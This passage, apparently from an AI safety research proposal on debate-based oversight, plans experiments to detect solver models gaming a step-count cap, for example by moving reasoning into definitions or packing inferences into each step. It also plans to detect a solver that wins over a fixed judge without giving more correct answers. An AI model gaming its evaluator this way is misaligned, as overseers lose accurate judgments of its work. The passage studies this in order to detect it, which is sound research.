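Comparing conditions 2 and 3 would give the clearest evidence of displacement. If solvers move steps into definitions when definitions aren't counted but stop when they are, and the judge then becomes more accurate, the gap in coverage was probably making the judge less accurate. Sales of closed-end funds in India followed this pattern when the regulator opened a gap and later closed it. If solvers in condition 3 instead start packing several inferences into each step, closing the first gap has only led them to use another.

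A test that finds no displacement might have ended too soon. The safety case sketch suggests training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to check whether the fixed one had been holding back better strategies. Researchers could adapt this by continuing to train the solver under the cap while the critic and judge stay fixed. If the solver then wins more often without giving more correct answers, it has found a new way to influence the judge, and researchers can read its arguments to see how.
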